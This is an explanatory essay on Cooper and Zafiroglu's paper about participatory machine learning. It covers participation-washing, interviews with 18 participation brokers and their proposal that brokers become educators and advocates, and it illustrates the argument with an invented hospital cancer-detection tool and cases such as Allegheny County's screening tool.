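# Ned Cooper and Alexandra Zafiroglu on forging relationships in participatory machine learning

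## The paper and the critique of participation it starts from

*From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) is a research paper by Ned Cooper and Alexandra Zafiroglu of the Australian National University, who presented it at CHI, the main academic conference on human-computer interaction. It is about participatory machine learning (participatory ML), which means including end users and people affected by a machine learning system in its design and development. Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that projects, even ones that researchers regard highly, usually fit participants into an engineering process that somebody else has already laid out. They want the people who run such projects to form lasting relationships with participants, teaching them about machine learning and speaking up for their interests.

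Cooper had trained in law and technology and, in 2022, published a review of community-collaborative computing research, which engages whole groups and communities instead of individual users. Zafiroglu supervised his doctorate. Both had run participatory processes, and they write that they share the aims of participatory ML, the field they criticize.

### Where participatory ML came from

One source of the field is participatory design, which began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when labour unions wanted a say in how employers brought computers into the workplace. The unions argued that workers knew their jobs better than system designers did, but they were also contesting who gets to decide. In *Power to the People*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) describe a different use of participatory design in the United States, where large companies took it up in the 1970s and 1980s to make better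 office technology, faster and for less money. Involving future users served that purpose, and nothing required that those users benefit. "Participation" has covered both practices ever since, and much of the argument about participatory ML is over which one a given project resembles.

The other source is a long record of problems with machine learning itself. Cooper and Zafiroglu cite research showing that systems worked worse for women, people of colour, people with disabilities and LGBTQ+ communities. Much early work in AI ethics responded to this in the laboratory, where technologists designed and tested systems meant for use elsewhere. Supporters of participatory ML wanted to move this work to the places where people live. Cooper and Zafiroglu consider the Participatory ML workshop at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning the most significant sign of the field's growth.

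It isn't always obvious who should participate. For example, when a tool helps doctors diagnose disease, the doctor is an end user, meaning someone who uses the system directly. The patient is an indirect stakeholder, because a wrong prediction can seriously harm the patient, who may never see the tool. A project could consult dozens of doctors and reasonably call itself participatory without ever speaking to a patient.

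### Participation-washing

In the year of the workshop, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, welcomed its call for more democratic and cooperative systems but warned that it could lead to "participation-washing", the use of superficial or extractive involvement to make a project look inclusive while participants gain little power or benefit. They had seen this in international development, where powerful agencies manufactured the consent of local communities, and in companies that invited users to "co-creation" sessions to collect product ideas. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022) published a longer version under the same title. Both describe participation as work, as consultation and as justice.

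Participation as work includes people who would never think of themselves as participants. ImageNet, the dataset of millions of pictures on which researchers built much of modern image recognition, depended on photographers who had put their pictures on the web and on low-paid online workers who labelled them. Drivers using Google Maps supply the movement data behind its traffic predictions. Hospital staff make up for the flaws in a new AI tool so that it functions at all. Sloane and colleagues call this extractive because it often happens without consent, acknowledgement or pay, and because the people doing it have little power over the terms. Attempts to repair biased datasets can be extractive too. In their example, Google sent contractors into the streets to collect photographs of the faces of people from minority groups, who signed a consent form and received nominal rewards. Sloane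 and colleagues recommend that companies ask for consent, offer a way to opt out, and compensate those who take part.

Birhane and colleagues hold that people participate only if they know they are participating, which most map users don't. Sloane and colleagues want to call this use participation because of the obligations that come with the word. In their view, a company whose product depends on somebody's labour owes that person something, whether or not the person noticed. The two groups are still closer than they sound, since neither thinks that having one's data harvested gives a person a say.

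Participation as consultation, such as a workshop, a design sprint or an online call for ideas, is closer to what most people picture. It is short, and the organisers make no commitment to the participants afterwards. It is common in architecture and urban planning, and some of the failures that Sloane and colleagues describe come from those fields. Experts often don't know how to run a good process or whom to invite. Where a city requires a workshop before it will grant a permit, experts can sit through it and then ignore what they heard. Sloane and colleagues don't reject consultation, which may be all a project can manage. They ask organisers to design it for each setting, check that they are hearing from the right people, and keep a record that later projects can use.

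Participation as justice means that designers work with people instead of for them, through long partnerships and frequent contact, and take an interest in the structural causes of harm. In the 2020 version, Sloane and colleagues wrote that trust requires "ongoing relationships based on mutual benefit, reciprocity, equity and justice". The same passage in the 2022 version omits that sentence but keeps the long-term partnerships. The omitted sentence is very near to what Cooper and Zafiroglu would ask for in 2024, so the demand for relationships was not new then. This form of participation can also go wrong when a company borrows the language of justice and changes nothing about how it works. Sloane and colleagues doubt that a company can design a just machine learning product, given the pressures it operates under. They ask for genuine, long-term partnerships with real sharing of knowledge.

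An argument about cost underlies all three. Machine learning products attract investors because they can spread to new users and places without costs rising in proportion. Participation is harder to spread this way because what a team learned from one community may not hold in the next, so it has to pay for the work again. A company may well consult people while building a product and then sell it in places where it has consulted nobody, leaving users there to cope with the errors. Sloane and colleagues conclude that developers must set money aside for participation as a product spreads, and they propose a searchable database of participation failures for designers to learn from. Their paper is conceptual and uses examples to show how participation goes wrong, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

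Birhane and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, add the case of Masakhane, an online community working on machine translation for African languages. Participation in it was excellent, but it still risked co-optation, in which somebody else captures the results of a participatory effort and sometimes its legitimacy. More than 400 people from over 20 countries took part. They set no entry requirements, voted on meeting agendas and moved freely between roles, and the translation project produced 46 benchmarks. A company with enough computing power could take the data, build a commercial product and return nothing to the speakers.

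Māori speakers in New Zealand anticipated that risk. In ten days in 2018 they recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language, then refused to share the data because they believed any technology built from it should primarily benefit Māori people. Birhane and colleagues consider the refusal itself a form of participation. They also argue that inclusion, which people often confuse with participation, does not guarantee it, since a person can belong to a group and never vote, write or act in it. Counting who was in the room therefore reveals very little about participation. It also misses people who are never invited, typically the worst-off and those without the time to seek an invitation.

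### How much power participants had

To judge how often participation falls short, researchers borrowed a scale from American city planning. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation*, drew on federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods, one of which she had advised. She defined participation as a redistribution of power and ranked it on eight rungs. She called the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, nonparticipation because officials use them to "educate" or "cure" the public. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are tokenism because citizens may hear, be heard and even give advice, but officials keep the right to decide. Citizens hold power of their own only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

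Arnstein's discussion of consultation is the most relevant to machine learning. Surveys of poor mothers kept finding that they most wanted small playgrounds. Arnstein wrote that most of the women had answered without knowing their options, and had guessed that a small request might get them something. Had they known that free health insurance was possible, they might have ranked playgrounds lower. The surveyors had recorded a real preference, but among the wrong set of choices. Arnstein acknowledged that the ladder is a simplification, that real life might have 150 rungs, and that neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc.

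Corbett, Denton and Erete (2023), in *Power and Public Participation in AI*, applied the ladder to recent research on participatory AI. Most of the work informed or consulted people, and little of it reached partnership or delegated power. They also complained that the papers' style often made it hard to tell how much power participants had.

Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, built a scale, based partly on Arnstein's, that runs from consulting people to including them, collaborating with them and letting them own the process. They used it to code 80 research papers. All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface. Only eight gave them any input into the model, such as which features it used or what it optimised for, and only eight involved them with the aim of shaping the system's scope and purpose. Project leads chose most of the participants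 in 74 of the 80 projects. Three projects kept community members involved from beginning to end.

No project in the set allowed participants to decide against using AI. That recalls Arnstein's mothers, but it is partly a result of how the papers were selected. Delgado and colleagues searched for papers about designing AI systems, and a community that turned AI down would probably not have produced one. They also interviewed 12 of the papers' authors, who said they had hoped to do more but scaled back because of deadlines, funding and performance targets set from above.

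These findings cover research published up to 2023. Two studies from 2026 give a later view, though neither is an exact replication. Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026), in *Participatory AI Justice in HCI*, began with 202 articles and narrowed them to 26 that dealt with participatory design, social justice and the design of AI systems together. They report that most of these articles show an "informing" relationship, in which researchers and participants exchange information, though they cite only ten of the 26 for this. Five advocate or attempt a partnership in which the two sides share power. The reviewers selected for a commitment to justice, so one would expect these articles to include more partnerships than average, which makes the small number more notable. But many of the 26 are theoretical, and one is the paper by Sloane and colleagues, so the review is better evidence of what researchers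 write than of what happens in projects.

Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, looked at projects themselves, using public records of 131 of them. Mushkani classed 39 as community-led and only six as public consultation. These results seem much more encouraging than those of the 2023 surveys, but they can't show whether practice has improved. The collection included only projects whose documents showed a way for people to influence decisions, which excluded most of the shallow consultation criticised in the surveys. It also isn't a census, and it leans towards North America and Europe.

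Mushkani's 2026 records do show where in a project people take part. They include participation in problem formulation, the stage at which a team decides what the system is for, in 85 of the 131 projects. The figure was 57 for evaluation, 16 for model training and nine for model development. So even in projects chosen because participants had some influence, engineers built the models almost entirely on their own. The records agree with the survey by Delgado and colleagues on this point, although the two sets were compiled very differently.

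By the time Cooper and Zafiroglu wrote, researchers had described the field's failings well, but they knew much less about how the projects they admired for their collaborative approach had worked. Published papers rarely record how the organisers decided whom to invite, or what they did when participants wanted to talk about something that could not be used in the model. Cooper and Zafiroglu call these organisers participation brokers, meaning people who bring participants into a project and turn their contributions into inputs for a system. The interviews by Delgado and colleagues had covered some of this, mainly the constraints that researchers work under. But researchers had largely not examined how brokers in well-regarded projects use and manage their own power over participants, so Cooper and Zafiroglu interviewed 18 of these brokers.

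## How participants are fitted into a machine learning project

Cooper and Zafiroglu spoke to each broker for an hour by video, in November 2022 and the first half of 2023. They began with people who had papers in the 2020 workshop on participatory ML and asked them to recommend other projects. They then approached the people behind those projects, giving priority to work outside North America and Europe. Of the 34 people they contacted, 18 took part. Ten worked in academia, five in civil society, two in industry and one in government. Many others in industry and government did not take part because of their workload or concerns about anonymity. Despite the priority given to other regions, nine of the projects were in the United States and only six were in Africa, South Asia or Latin America.

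The approach follows the anthropologist Laura Nader, who wrote in 1972 about "studying up", which means researching people who hold power instead of only those who lack it. In participatory ML, the people who hold power include the brokers. Cooper and Zafiroglu interviewed no participants, so when a broker says that a training session gave people real influence, a reader can't tell whether those people would agree.

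Cooper and Zafiroglu also chose projects for their good reputation among researchers. They acknowledge that a well-regarded project may not have been effective or fair, and they didn't measure whether participation improved any system or benefited participants. They heard little from people who are sceptical of participation or new to it. The interviews are therefore weak evidence about which methods work, but better evidence about difficulties, because a problem that troubles committed brokers in admired projects probably troubles ordinary projects at least as much.

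Cooper and Zafiroglu analysed the transcripts using reflexive thematic analysis. Cooper labelled passages with codes and revised the codes with Zafiroglu over three rounds, and they then developed themes from the codes together. Braun and Clarke (2023), in *Approaches to thematic analysis*, warn against treating themes as "diamonds scattered in the sand" that a researcher merely picks up. In their example, a study of people with a blood disorder, "Experiences with GPs" is only a topic, while "GPs are dismissive and obstructive" is a theme, because it interprets what the patients wrote. Such a theme can be stronger or weaker, but not correct or incorrect. So when Cooper and Zafiroglu write that "several" or "most" brokers did something, they are giving their reading of 18 conversations, not survey results.

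To follow a project from start to finish, suppose a hospital wants a tool that examines scans and flags likely cancers. The tool is invented, but medical diagnosis comes up in the interviews, and published research shows how real projects of this kind treat doctors and patients.

### Choosing who takes part

Organisations have practical reasons to run participatory projects, such as making a system more accurate or making its deployment look legitimate. Most of the brokers also had personal reasons. P1 (the paper identifies interviewees only by number) wanted to "open up space for others to do something with ML", which included deciding what a model should be for. P9, whose project was in Africa, said that "we don't just want to become consumers of these technologies".

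Brokers usually prioritised a system's intended users, and they relied heavily on organisations and communities they already knew. P3 thought it crucial to have "a trusted partner, a convener". Working through these groups makes recruitment easier, and some brokers also saw it as a way to balance power, presumably because an established group can stand up to a broker better than strangers can. But people with no connection to those groups may never hear of the project.

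In the cancer example, the broker would start with the hospital's doctors. Patients have at least as much at stake, but they are indirect stakeholders, whom brokers found much harder to involve. "We're nowhere near having patients participate in algorithm development," said P17, who for now just hoped for more transparency. Smiley, Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological and reporting quality of machine learning studies on cancer diagnosis*, checked 45 recent studies of machine learning for cancer diagnosis, treatment and prognosis, and found that none reported involving patients or the public. Some teams may have involved patients without reporting it, but probably few did.

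Part of the difficulty is contact. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 12 people with indirect relationships to AI systems for *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*. They point out that practitioners can inform the people they deal with directly but have very little opportunity to inform anyone else. Another part is interest. P11 asked, "Who cares enough to be part of it in the first place?"

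Some brokers doubted that wide inclusion was desirable. P13 asked whether "someone who only consumes a product needs to be included", and P17 insisted that "innovation is not a consensus-building process". These doubts are reasonable, since many people affected by a system don't want to discuss it, and a project that needed everybody's agreement might never finish. But P17's point is an argument against giving every group a veto, and a team can ask patients what worries them without giving them a veto. The answer to P13's question depends on what is at stake. The doubt has some force for a music recommender, but a patient is more than a consumer when the tool could miss their cancer.

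### Deciding what to build

The brokers had started most of the projects, so someone interested in machine learning was usually involved before the participants were. The next step, problem formulation, meant turning a general conversation about a community's troubles into a task a model could do. This was hard in the abstract. According to P2, people who hear that the conversation will be about data or automated decisions tend to ask "what is that and why is it relevant to me?"

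Several brokers therefore recommended showing people a working model. P7 said that very few people understand the aim of a project "until they see a model do something in practice". A demonstration lets participants suggest uses and object to details, so it works better than asking them to imagine a technology they have never seen.

A demonstration can settle whether to use machine learning before anyone has discussed it. Suppose doctors complain that patients wait three weeks for a scan result. The broker shows them a model that sorts scans by urgency, and they are impressed. From then on, they discuss which scans to sort and how accurate the sorting must be, rather than other options that might shorten the wait, such as hiring another radiologist. Cooper and Zafiroglu take this objection from Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and Donald Martin, who wrote that using machine learning tools at this stage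 may rule out the decision not to use machine learning at all. P8 saw the same danger where participants have less power than the experts, and described "a rush to adopt technical solutions".

In *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics*, Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) call problem formulation a key source of bias that greatly affects how fair the finished system is. For example, if the hospital decides to predict which patients will return for treatment, the model may learn who can afford the journey. Careful labelling afterwards won't make it predict who is ill.

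Prototypes don't have to narrow the discussion. P11 based some on public systems already in use, to "probe the environment" and ask people how machine learning was affecting society. Someone who isn't hoping to build a system can more easily ask whether it should exist.

### Turning what people know into data

Data collection is the first opportunity to involve participants in making the model itself. P15 described how hard it was to get people to "express their concerns and needs correctly", which in practice meant expressing them as data that a machine could process. Several brokers wrote tutorials or ran training sessions, believing that people who know how a model learns will see why it needs a particular kind of data. Others let participants report whether the instructions were clear and whether the data reflected their own interests as well as the model's requirements.

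Such instructions can be very detailed. *ORBIT* (2021) is a dataset of videos that blind and low-vision people recorded to help build an object-recognition tool. The researchers asked each person to film at least ten objects, two of them large or immovable, and to film different sides of an object in time with a tick that sounded every five seconds. For another kind of video, participants set up a cluttered scene like one from daily life and kept a hand in view as an anchor. These techniques helped people who could not check the picture keep the object in the frame. They produced useful training data, but videos of this kind give participants no way to say what they think of the tool.

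The patients in the cancer example have even less to do, because the hospital already has their scans. *Using Arts‐Based Methods to Involve People Living in Tower Hamlets*, a 2026 article on health research in London, calls it "passive participation" when researchers train models on records from patients' routine appointments without any direct input from the patients. Sloane and colleagues had objected to much the same thing in their account of participation as work.

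Doctors contribute most at the next step, labelling the scans. A radiologist looking at a scan may know that the scanner often leaves a shadow in one corner, or she may want to see the patient again in six months before deciding whether it shows cancer. If the labelling screen offers only "cancer" and "no cancer", she picks one, and the dataset records nothing else. Cooper and Zafiroglu describe this as a tension between the messy, contextual information that participation produces and the neat, machine-readable information that machine learning requires. Brokers told them that participants became frustrated when a conversation about their problems narrowed to data formats, and P16 said that "sometimes the community just doesn't want to engage that way."

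Brokers decided which labels participants could choose from, partly because of how the technology works. A classification model learns to sort examples into a list of categories, so a team usually settles the list before labelling begins, and changing it later can mean relabelling thousands of examples. The person who knows what the model requires is best placed to write the list. A broker could still write it with the doctors, and might then learn that they want a category for "look again in six months". But this takes a skill that employers value less than data processing and modelling. P12 said that many people who design labelling tasks don't feel they have "the right background or training" to involve others in them.

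Even people whom researchers recognise as experts contribute mainly in this narrow way. For *What Makes An Expert?*, Díaz and Smith (2024) reviewed 112 publications that described building machine learning systems with experts or expertise in mind. They found that researchers tended to draw on "textbook knowledge", meaning discrete facts that a person can memorise and reproduce, and often collected it through labelling. Researchers rarely sought knowledge from outside formal education and professional certification. By that standard, a patient who has lived with cancer for ten years generally would not count as an expert, although the radiologist would.

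### Building and testing the model

Participants are mostly absent once the data is ready. Data scientists then choose how to process it and how to train and adjust the model. P11 said they make "a lot of choices" even when they have well-developed requirements to follow. Most interviewees thought this was the hardest stage to open to participants. Researchers have proposed some methods, such as interfaces that let people state their preferences to a model, but P10 didn't think "the tools are there yet".

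Several brokers gave reasons for leaving participants out. One was that the work is technically complicated, and supporting people without the training would take a lot of resources. Another was that including them matters less than it seems. "Once you have labelled data, you are most of the way there," said P1. P4 preferred to build versions quickly and change them in response to feedback.

The argument from difficulty is stronger than the argument from unimportance. Any cancer tool will sometimes miss a tumour and sometimes raise a false alarm, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Somebody has to decide how many healthy people it is acceptable to frighten in order to catch one tumour early. An engineer can settle this with a single number, but patients know most about both kinds of error and don't need to program to have a view. The article on Tower Hamlets mentions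 a medical precedent, in which a community redeveloped a flawed algorithm for allocating kidney transplants and patients influenced the moral trade-offs. P4's quick versions could serve the same purpose if patients are among the testers and the number can still be changed.

Brokers were more eager to bring people back for evaluation, the stage P4 described as asking "does this actually work?" Some wanted the people who had collected the data to return for a technical assessment of the results. Others, especially in specialist fields such as health and law, wanted the intended users to test the whole application in realistic conditions. In the cancer example, specialists would label the scans and general physicians would later test the tool.

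There is a good case for involving intended users, because they notice problems unrelated to accuracy. CanRisk, a tool that predicts the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, was already in use when general practitioners reported that completing it took longer than a typical appointment. *From bedside to bench*, a 2026 article on clinical prediction, suggests that involving them earlier might have prevented this. But in *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, a 2026 interview study on cancer care, most of the professionals reported few chances to help design the tools they ended up using. Those who were involved often gave feedback on a demonstration or during validation.

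Participants had the most power in some projects in the Global South. Data scientists there did not always live in the community, and local experts could, as P6 put it, "take control of testing and validating outputs". These experts decided whether a model improved on the existing system and whether it was ready to use. P14 thought this challenged the common assumption in participatory AI that a model has to be perfect, and raised the question of who decides when it is "good enough". For people with a poor system or none, a mediocre model this year may be worth more than an excellent one in five years, and outsiders who insist on perfection make that choice for them.

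This comes closer to Arnstein's delegated power than anything else in the interviews. But people who judge a finished model can only accept or reject it, and they had no say in what to build. Cooper and Zafiroglu also don't report whether any of these groups rejected a model, which would be the clearest sign that their power was real.

The interviews took place just as chatbots were becoming popular, and the same division of labour has since appeared in at least one chatbot project. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, describe 12 weeks that Szymanski spent inside a university team building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. A scholar from the university's teaching centre set the project's aims, a role many experts don't get. The centre's consultants supplied model conversations for training and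 helped write the criteria for judging answers, while three developers built the system. When the developers ran short of examples from the consultants, they used data augmentation to expand the dataset artificially. The consultants grew tired of repetitive tasks, struggled to write criteria because they knew little about AI, and worried about having their knowledge embedded in training data. The study covers only one team, but Szymanski observed it directly for about 70 hours and did not have to rely on people's memories.

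### After the system is in use

By the end of a project, participants had usually learned how machine learning works and what it might do for them, and data scientists had learned about the places where people would use their systems. Many brokers found that facilitating this exchange brought them little professional recognition. Academic venues favored results that would hold anywhere, but the brokers had worked closely with one group in one place. They rarely got credit for the number or diversity of their participants. P11 said, "In terms of engineering, [participation] is not traceable." Some data scientists resented the process from the start because it disrupted their usual way of working and left less time for the technical questions they enjoyed.

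Several brokers hoped to spread their work by getting the approach right with one group, then adapting it for others while fine-tuning the model. P17 called this "mass customisation and mass localisation". It only partly answers Sloane and colleagues' worry about cost, since each new group still needs its own relationship. In *Reimagining Participation in Machine Learning Research and Development*, the doctoral thesis that includes this study, Cooper (2025) later argued that scaling up a system changes participation "from relational to procedural". For example, once a system has spread to many hospitals, a doctor with a complaint will probably fill in a form instead of telephoning the broker.

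Even cancer care projects that set out to involve people rarely do so after deployment. Dantas, Reigada and colleagues (2026), in *Co-research in the development of AI and digital health tools*, reviewed 40 studies in which patients, caregivers or members of the public had helped with digital tools. Thirty-two covered design and early development, ten covered implementation, and none covered governance or monitoring once a tool was in use. Only two of the 40 explicitly dealt with AI or similar data-driven methods, so the review mostly concerns simpler technology such as phone apps, where participation should be easier.

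Brokers in civil society usually began their work at the deployment stage. They brought people together to question or campaign against an existing system. P3 said that many people have doubts about technology policy but "lack the confidence to ask hard questions". In a few projects in the Global South, brokers looked for local professionals who were struggling with systems built by organisations in the Global North. P5 thought that getting such a system to work was a form of participation that receives too little recognition. P5 also recommended telling the story of one affected person, because the phrase "communities impacted by data" is too abstract for most listeners.

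### How power affects the fit

Cooper and Zafiroglu don't use "fitting" to imply bad faith. Most of these brokers wanted to share power, and several of their methods did give people more of it. But brokers and data scientists usually brought the technical knowledge and the resources. Cooper and Zafiroglu see this unequal organisational, economic and decision-making power as a second tension, which also affects the tension over data. The radiologists' complaint about the labelling screen might have led to a new screen if they had been paying for the cancer tool. Since they weren't, it was easier to train them to use the existing one.

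The inequality extends to learning, because brokers learned from participants about their work and lives and also decided what participants would learn about machine learning. A tutorial on lighting and camera angles makes participants better at supplying data, but they don't learn from it how the team will weigh missed tumours against false alarms, or that they could ask for a project without a model. Cooper and Zafiroglu concluded that better tutorials would not be enough and that the broker's job would have to change.

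## The proposal that brokers become educators and advocates

A hospital that holds one patient workshop to get a photograph for its annual report is participation-washing. The invented hospital with the cancer tool may not be doing this. Its broker may very much want patients to have a say, and still fit them into a project in which they can change very little.

Participation-washing and fitting are closer than they first appear. Sloane and colleagues warned in 2020 that talk of "ethical AI" was covering for business as usual "despite good intentions", so their critique did not depend on anyone acting in bad faith. The idea of fitting explains how this happens to well-meaning people, and that changes the remedy. Exposing insincere organisers would help against participation-washing, but a sincere team that fits its participants would have no bad motives to expose and would carry on as before.

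Cooper and Zafiroglu say less about the organisations behind the projects and their motives. An organisation that is participation-washing can employ a sincere broker, and may even prefer one, since participants are more likely to trust them. So the good faith of these 18 people doesn't rule out participation-washing in their projects.

### Teaching end users and arguing for them

Cooper and Zafiroglu want brokers to become activists, by which they mean people who form lasting relationships with participants, take their side and help them imagine alternatives. They describe the role briefly, mostly in terms of what it "may" involve, so the proposal is more a direction for the field than a set of instructions.

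Brokers would start by teaching end users about machine learning and what it could be used for. Several brokers had already run tutorials so that participants would supply usable data, and the proposal extends these. The radiologists in the cancer example might learn how the team weighs missed tumours against false alarms, as well as how to fill in the labelling screen. It matters a lot who decides what is taught, because a broker with a deadline for labelled scans will be tempted to teach only labelling.

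Ajmani and colleagues interviewed an activist, whom they call Kayla, who supports AI literacy but worried that it might shift responsibility for safety from companies and regulators onto individuals. She asked what other product demands so much literacy. People expect their kitchen appliances to be safe without having to study them. She has a point about safety, since no patient should have to understand a cancer tool before it can be trusted. But patients who want a say in how many false alarms are acceptable have to know that somebody is choosing the number.

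Brokers could also use speculative design, in which people invent fictional technologies to question real ones. Cooper and Zafiroglu cite research that used imaginary camera cars to explore what public AI would look like if people could dispute it. For *AI for Abolition?* (2025), researchers tried something similar with practitioners of transformative and restorative justice, which try to repair harm instead of punishing it. They interviewed nine practitioners and invited six of them to a "dreaming session". They first presented their findings for the practitioners to check, then gave a short primer on AI. The practitioners split into three groups to imagine technologies, then decided together which features mattered most.

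The order is sensible, because the practitioners had described their own work at length before anyone taught them about AI. But ending a session with a list of features, like showing people a working model, encourages them to assume that something should be built. Developers are also not obliged to build any of the features listed.

The education is supposed to run both ways. Cooper and Zafiroglu borrow the phrase "reverse tutelage" for brokers learning from end users about the places where a system will operate, as well as collecting information from them. A broker who only asks a radiologist which scans show cancer, for example, might not learn that she reads scans at the end of a twelve-hour shift and will switch off any tool that raises too many false alarms at that hour.

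What a broker learns from a community may not reach the engineers. For *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) interviewed five researchers with experience of participatory AI. Two described teams that had split into one group for community engagement and another for the technology, with the technical researchers fairly separate from decisions about the community. In a team like that, a broker can learn a great deal about, for example, night shifts without the engineers changing the model.

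Finally, the broker argues for end users' interests wherever computing research and development happens. This can mean contradicting the people who pay the broker's salary, and Cooper and Zafiroglu don't discuss what happens then. A professor with a permanent post can presumably do this more often, and at less risk, than someone on a company contract.

### Turning frustration into feedback

Patients and other indirect stakeholders are harder to reach, and those who do come forward are often angry about a system already in use. Cooper and Zafiroglu want brokers to treat frustration, refusal and dissent as "viable forms of agency and key sources of feedback". Brokers would again begin with education, since P5 said that people need "a certain kind of literacy" to navigate the data that represents them. Brokers would then need ways to put complaints into a form that developers and policymakers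 can use. Cooper and Zafiroglu suggest turning personal stories into technical feedback and building platforms for collaborative audits, where data scientists and people who object to a system could examine it together. They say that both need further work.

Some dissent is easy to turn into information that developers can use. Since 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a tool that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment when somebody calls its hotline. An independent analysis found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between the rates at which the county took up reports about Black and white children. Hotline workers reduced the disparity to 9% by using their own judgement. A developer could learn a lot from a record of when those workers disagreed with the score.

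Developers can't easily treat other dissent as a fault to be fixed, because it objects to the premise of the tool. Affected families, for example, told researchers that the tool treats poverty as though it were a sign of bad parenting. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, looked for this objection in the county's official documents and found no sign that officials had considered it. The county counted six community meetings about the project, but the stakeholders it named were staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge, and no family appeared as a participant.

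Pandey and Saxena studied 22 documents from Allegheny, Detroit and Oakland. In Detroit in 2020, the organiser Tawana Petty told the city council that the city was using racially biased facial recognition on Black residents while predominantly white cities were banning it. After the council voted, one councillor explained the vote by saying that victims of crime wanted every available tool. Pandey and Saxena argue that Petty's criticism of racial surveillance was recorded as one preference about public safety to weigh against another. They call this the legibility trap, in which institutions record the kinds of input that fit their categories and filter out refusal, whatever the people involved intend.

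If Pandey and Saxena are right, turning refusal into feedback can weaken it. "Don't build this" can become "residents raised concerns about accuracy." But their argument has some gaps. They chose the three places to illustrate different forms of the trap, and they hold that Oakland, where residents partly escaped it, doesn't count against the theory. The Detroit council may also have understood Petty and disagreed. The Allegheny evidence is more convincing, because anyone can search the documents and see that families are missing from them.

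Oakland's law is the most useful part of the comparison. The city council may approve surveillance technology only after considering the recommendation of a Privacy Advisory Commission and deciding that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. People therefore have a place to object before the purchase, and they can oppose it outright. But the commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of failing to provide documents the volunteers had requested.

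A broker working with angry patients might do more good by finding the meeting where someone can still say no than by designing a better complaint form. Cooper and Zafiroglu's proposal allows for this, since they want dissent to reach policy processes as well as developers, but they don't explain how a refusal would bind anyone.

### Who the broker speaks for

The 18 interviews support only part of the proposal. Some brokers mainly gathered information from participants, while others also taught them and argued for their interests elsewhere. Cooper and Zafiroglu don't report how many did so, or whether the projects with teaching and advocacy turned out better. The interviews suggest that brokers can be activists, but offer little evidence that they should be. That argument comes largely from earlier work in action research and participatory design, whose writers urged researchers to take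 a stance in support of participants, and from *Data Feminism*, a 2020 book by Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein.

Cooper and Zafiroglu also don't ask who authorises a broker to speak for anyone. The Scandinavian tradition's answer was the trade union. Pandey and Saxena point out that a union independent of the employer backed the agreement in UTOPIA, one of the tradition's best-known projects. Union members can usually vote out a representative who gets their wishes wrong, but the patients in the cancer example didn't choose the broker and can't dismiss one. In Allegheny's records, professionals stood in for families, probably without meaning any harm, and an activist broker could easily do the same.

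The broker may also have to choose between participants, because under the proposal the same person advocates for end users and attends to the dissent of indirect stakeholders. If the radiologists want fewer false alarms because they are exhausted, and the patients want the tool to miss fewer tumours, taking a stance in support of participants doesn't settle which group to support.

Whether activism reduces a broker's power depends on what the broker asks for. Brokers already decide who takes part and what those people learn. If they also tell the engineers what patients want, patients depend on them even more. A broker who argued for patients to control a budget, or to have the right to stop the project, would give up some of that power.

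The activists in the study by Ajmani and colleagues had a different claim to speak. Most of them were not brokers and had come to activism through their own work with data. Katie (the names are pseudonyms) labelled data online until a task asked her to tag photographs of border crossings, and she realised she might be helping with something she opposed. Fiona had moderated gruesome videos of the war in her home country, and later created a support group for other moderators. These activists spoke from their own experience, but they had little support, and the work took time and energy.

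Katie and Fiona both valued going to research conferences to tell their stories. Only three of the study's 12 interviewees were activists, so the study can't show what activists in general need. But it does suggest that brokers could take on the modest job of getting people like Katie onto conference programmes and letting them speak for themselves.

### What it takes to keep a relationship going

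Cooper and Zafiroglu don't define a good relationship or explain how to measure one. Mushkani's test for selecting projects, whether people have a documented way to influence decisions, could fill part of this gap. But a hospital could pass this test with a patient committee that nobody listens to. If the legibility trap is real, a well-kept record of participation is weak evidence that participants changed anything.

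How long a relationship lasts is easier to check. Kim and colleagues studied how 37 projects recruited participants, and interviewed five of the ten researchers they approached. These researchers generally wanted long partnerships, and community groups had made it clear to one of them that it was unacceptable to arrive, produce research and leave. In one arrangement they described, a senior researcher maintains the relationship for years while students join for individual projects, so the partnership doesn't end when a student graduates.

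Funding and career incentives made this difficult for researchers. They had to find funding for their partners as well as themselves, and little was available for maintaining a system once it existed. Their careers also depended on technical contributions, which a community's problem may not require. One researcher suggested that people who wanted social impact without the extra work might do better with open-source projects.

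Three of the five reported that nonprofits had stopped using the tools after the researchers handed them over. In some cases the researchers had moved to other universities, and in others the nonprofit had changed how it collected data, which made the algorithm obsolete. Three out of five is a strikingly high share, but the sample is very small, and Kim and colleagues didn't interview the community groups, who might have given different reasons.

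Partners can benefit from a project even if they don't use the tool it produces. One nonprofit chose not to use the algorithm day to day but benefited from administrative work the research had provided. Other partners gained funding or more legitimacy with governments. Cooper and Zafiroglu want projects to create value for participants as well as development teams, and by that standard some of these projects may have succeeded, even if an engineer might count them as failures.

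Relationships can also make a project more closed. All five researchers relied heavily on personal networks to find partners. One warned that if you stay too close to home, "you're just talking to the same people with the same interests". The alternative, contacting strangers, has had mixed results. Another interviewee's colleague emailed dozens of local nonprofits and couldn't establish a single collaboration.

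Hall, Dalal and colleagues (2025) describe this work in more detail in *The Human Labour of Data Work*. Their project, World Wide Dishes, collected information about 765 dishes from 106 countries, with names in 131 languages, because web data represents many food cultures badly. More than 170 people took part as contributors or as "community ambassadors", who recruited and helped people from their own regions.

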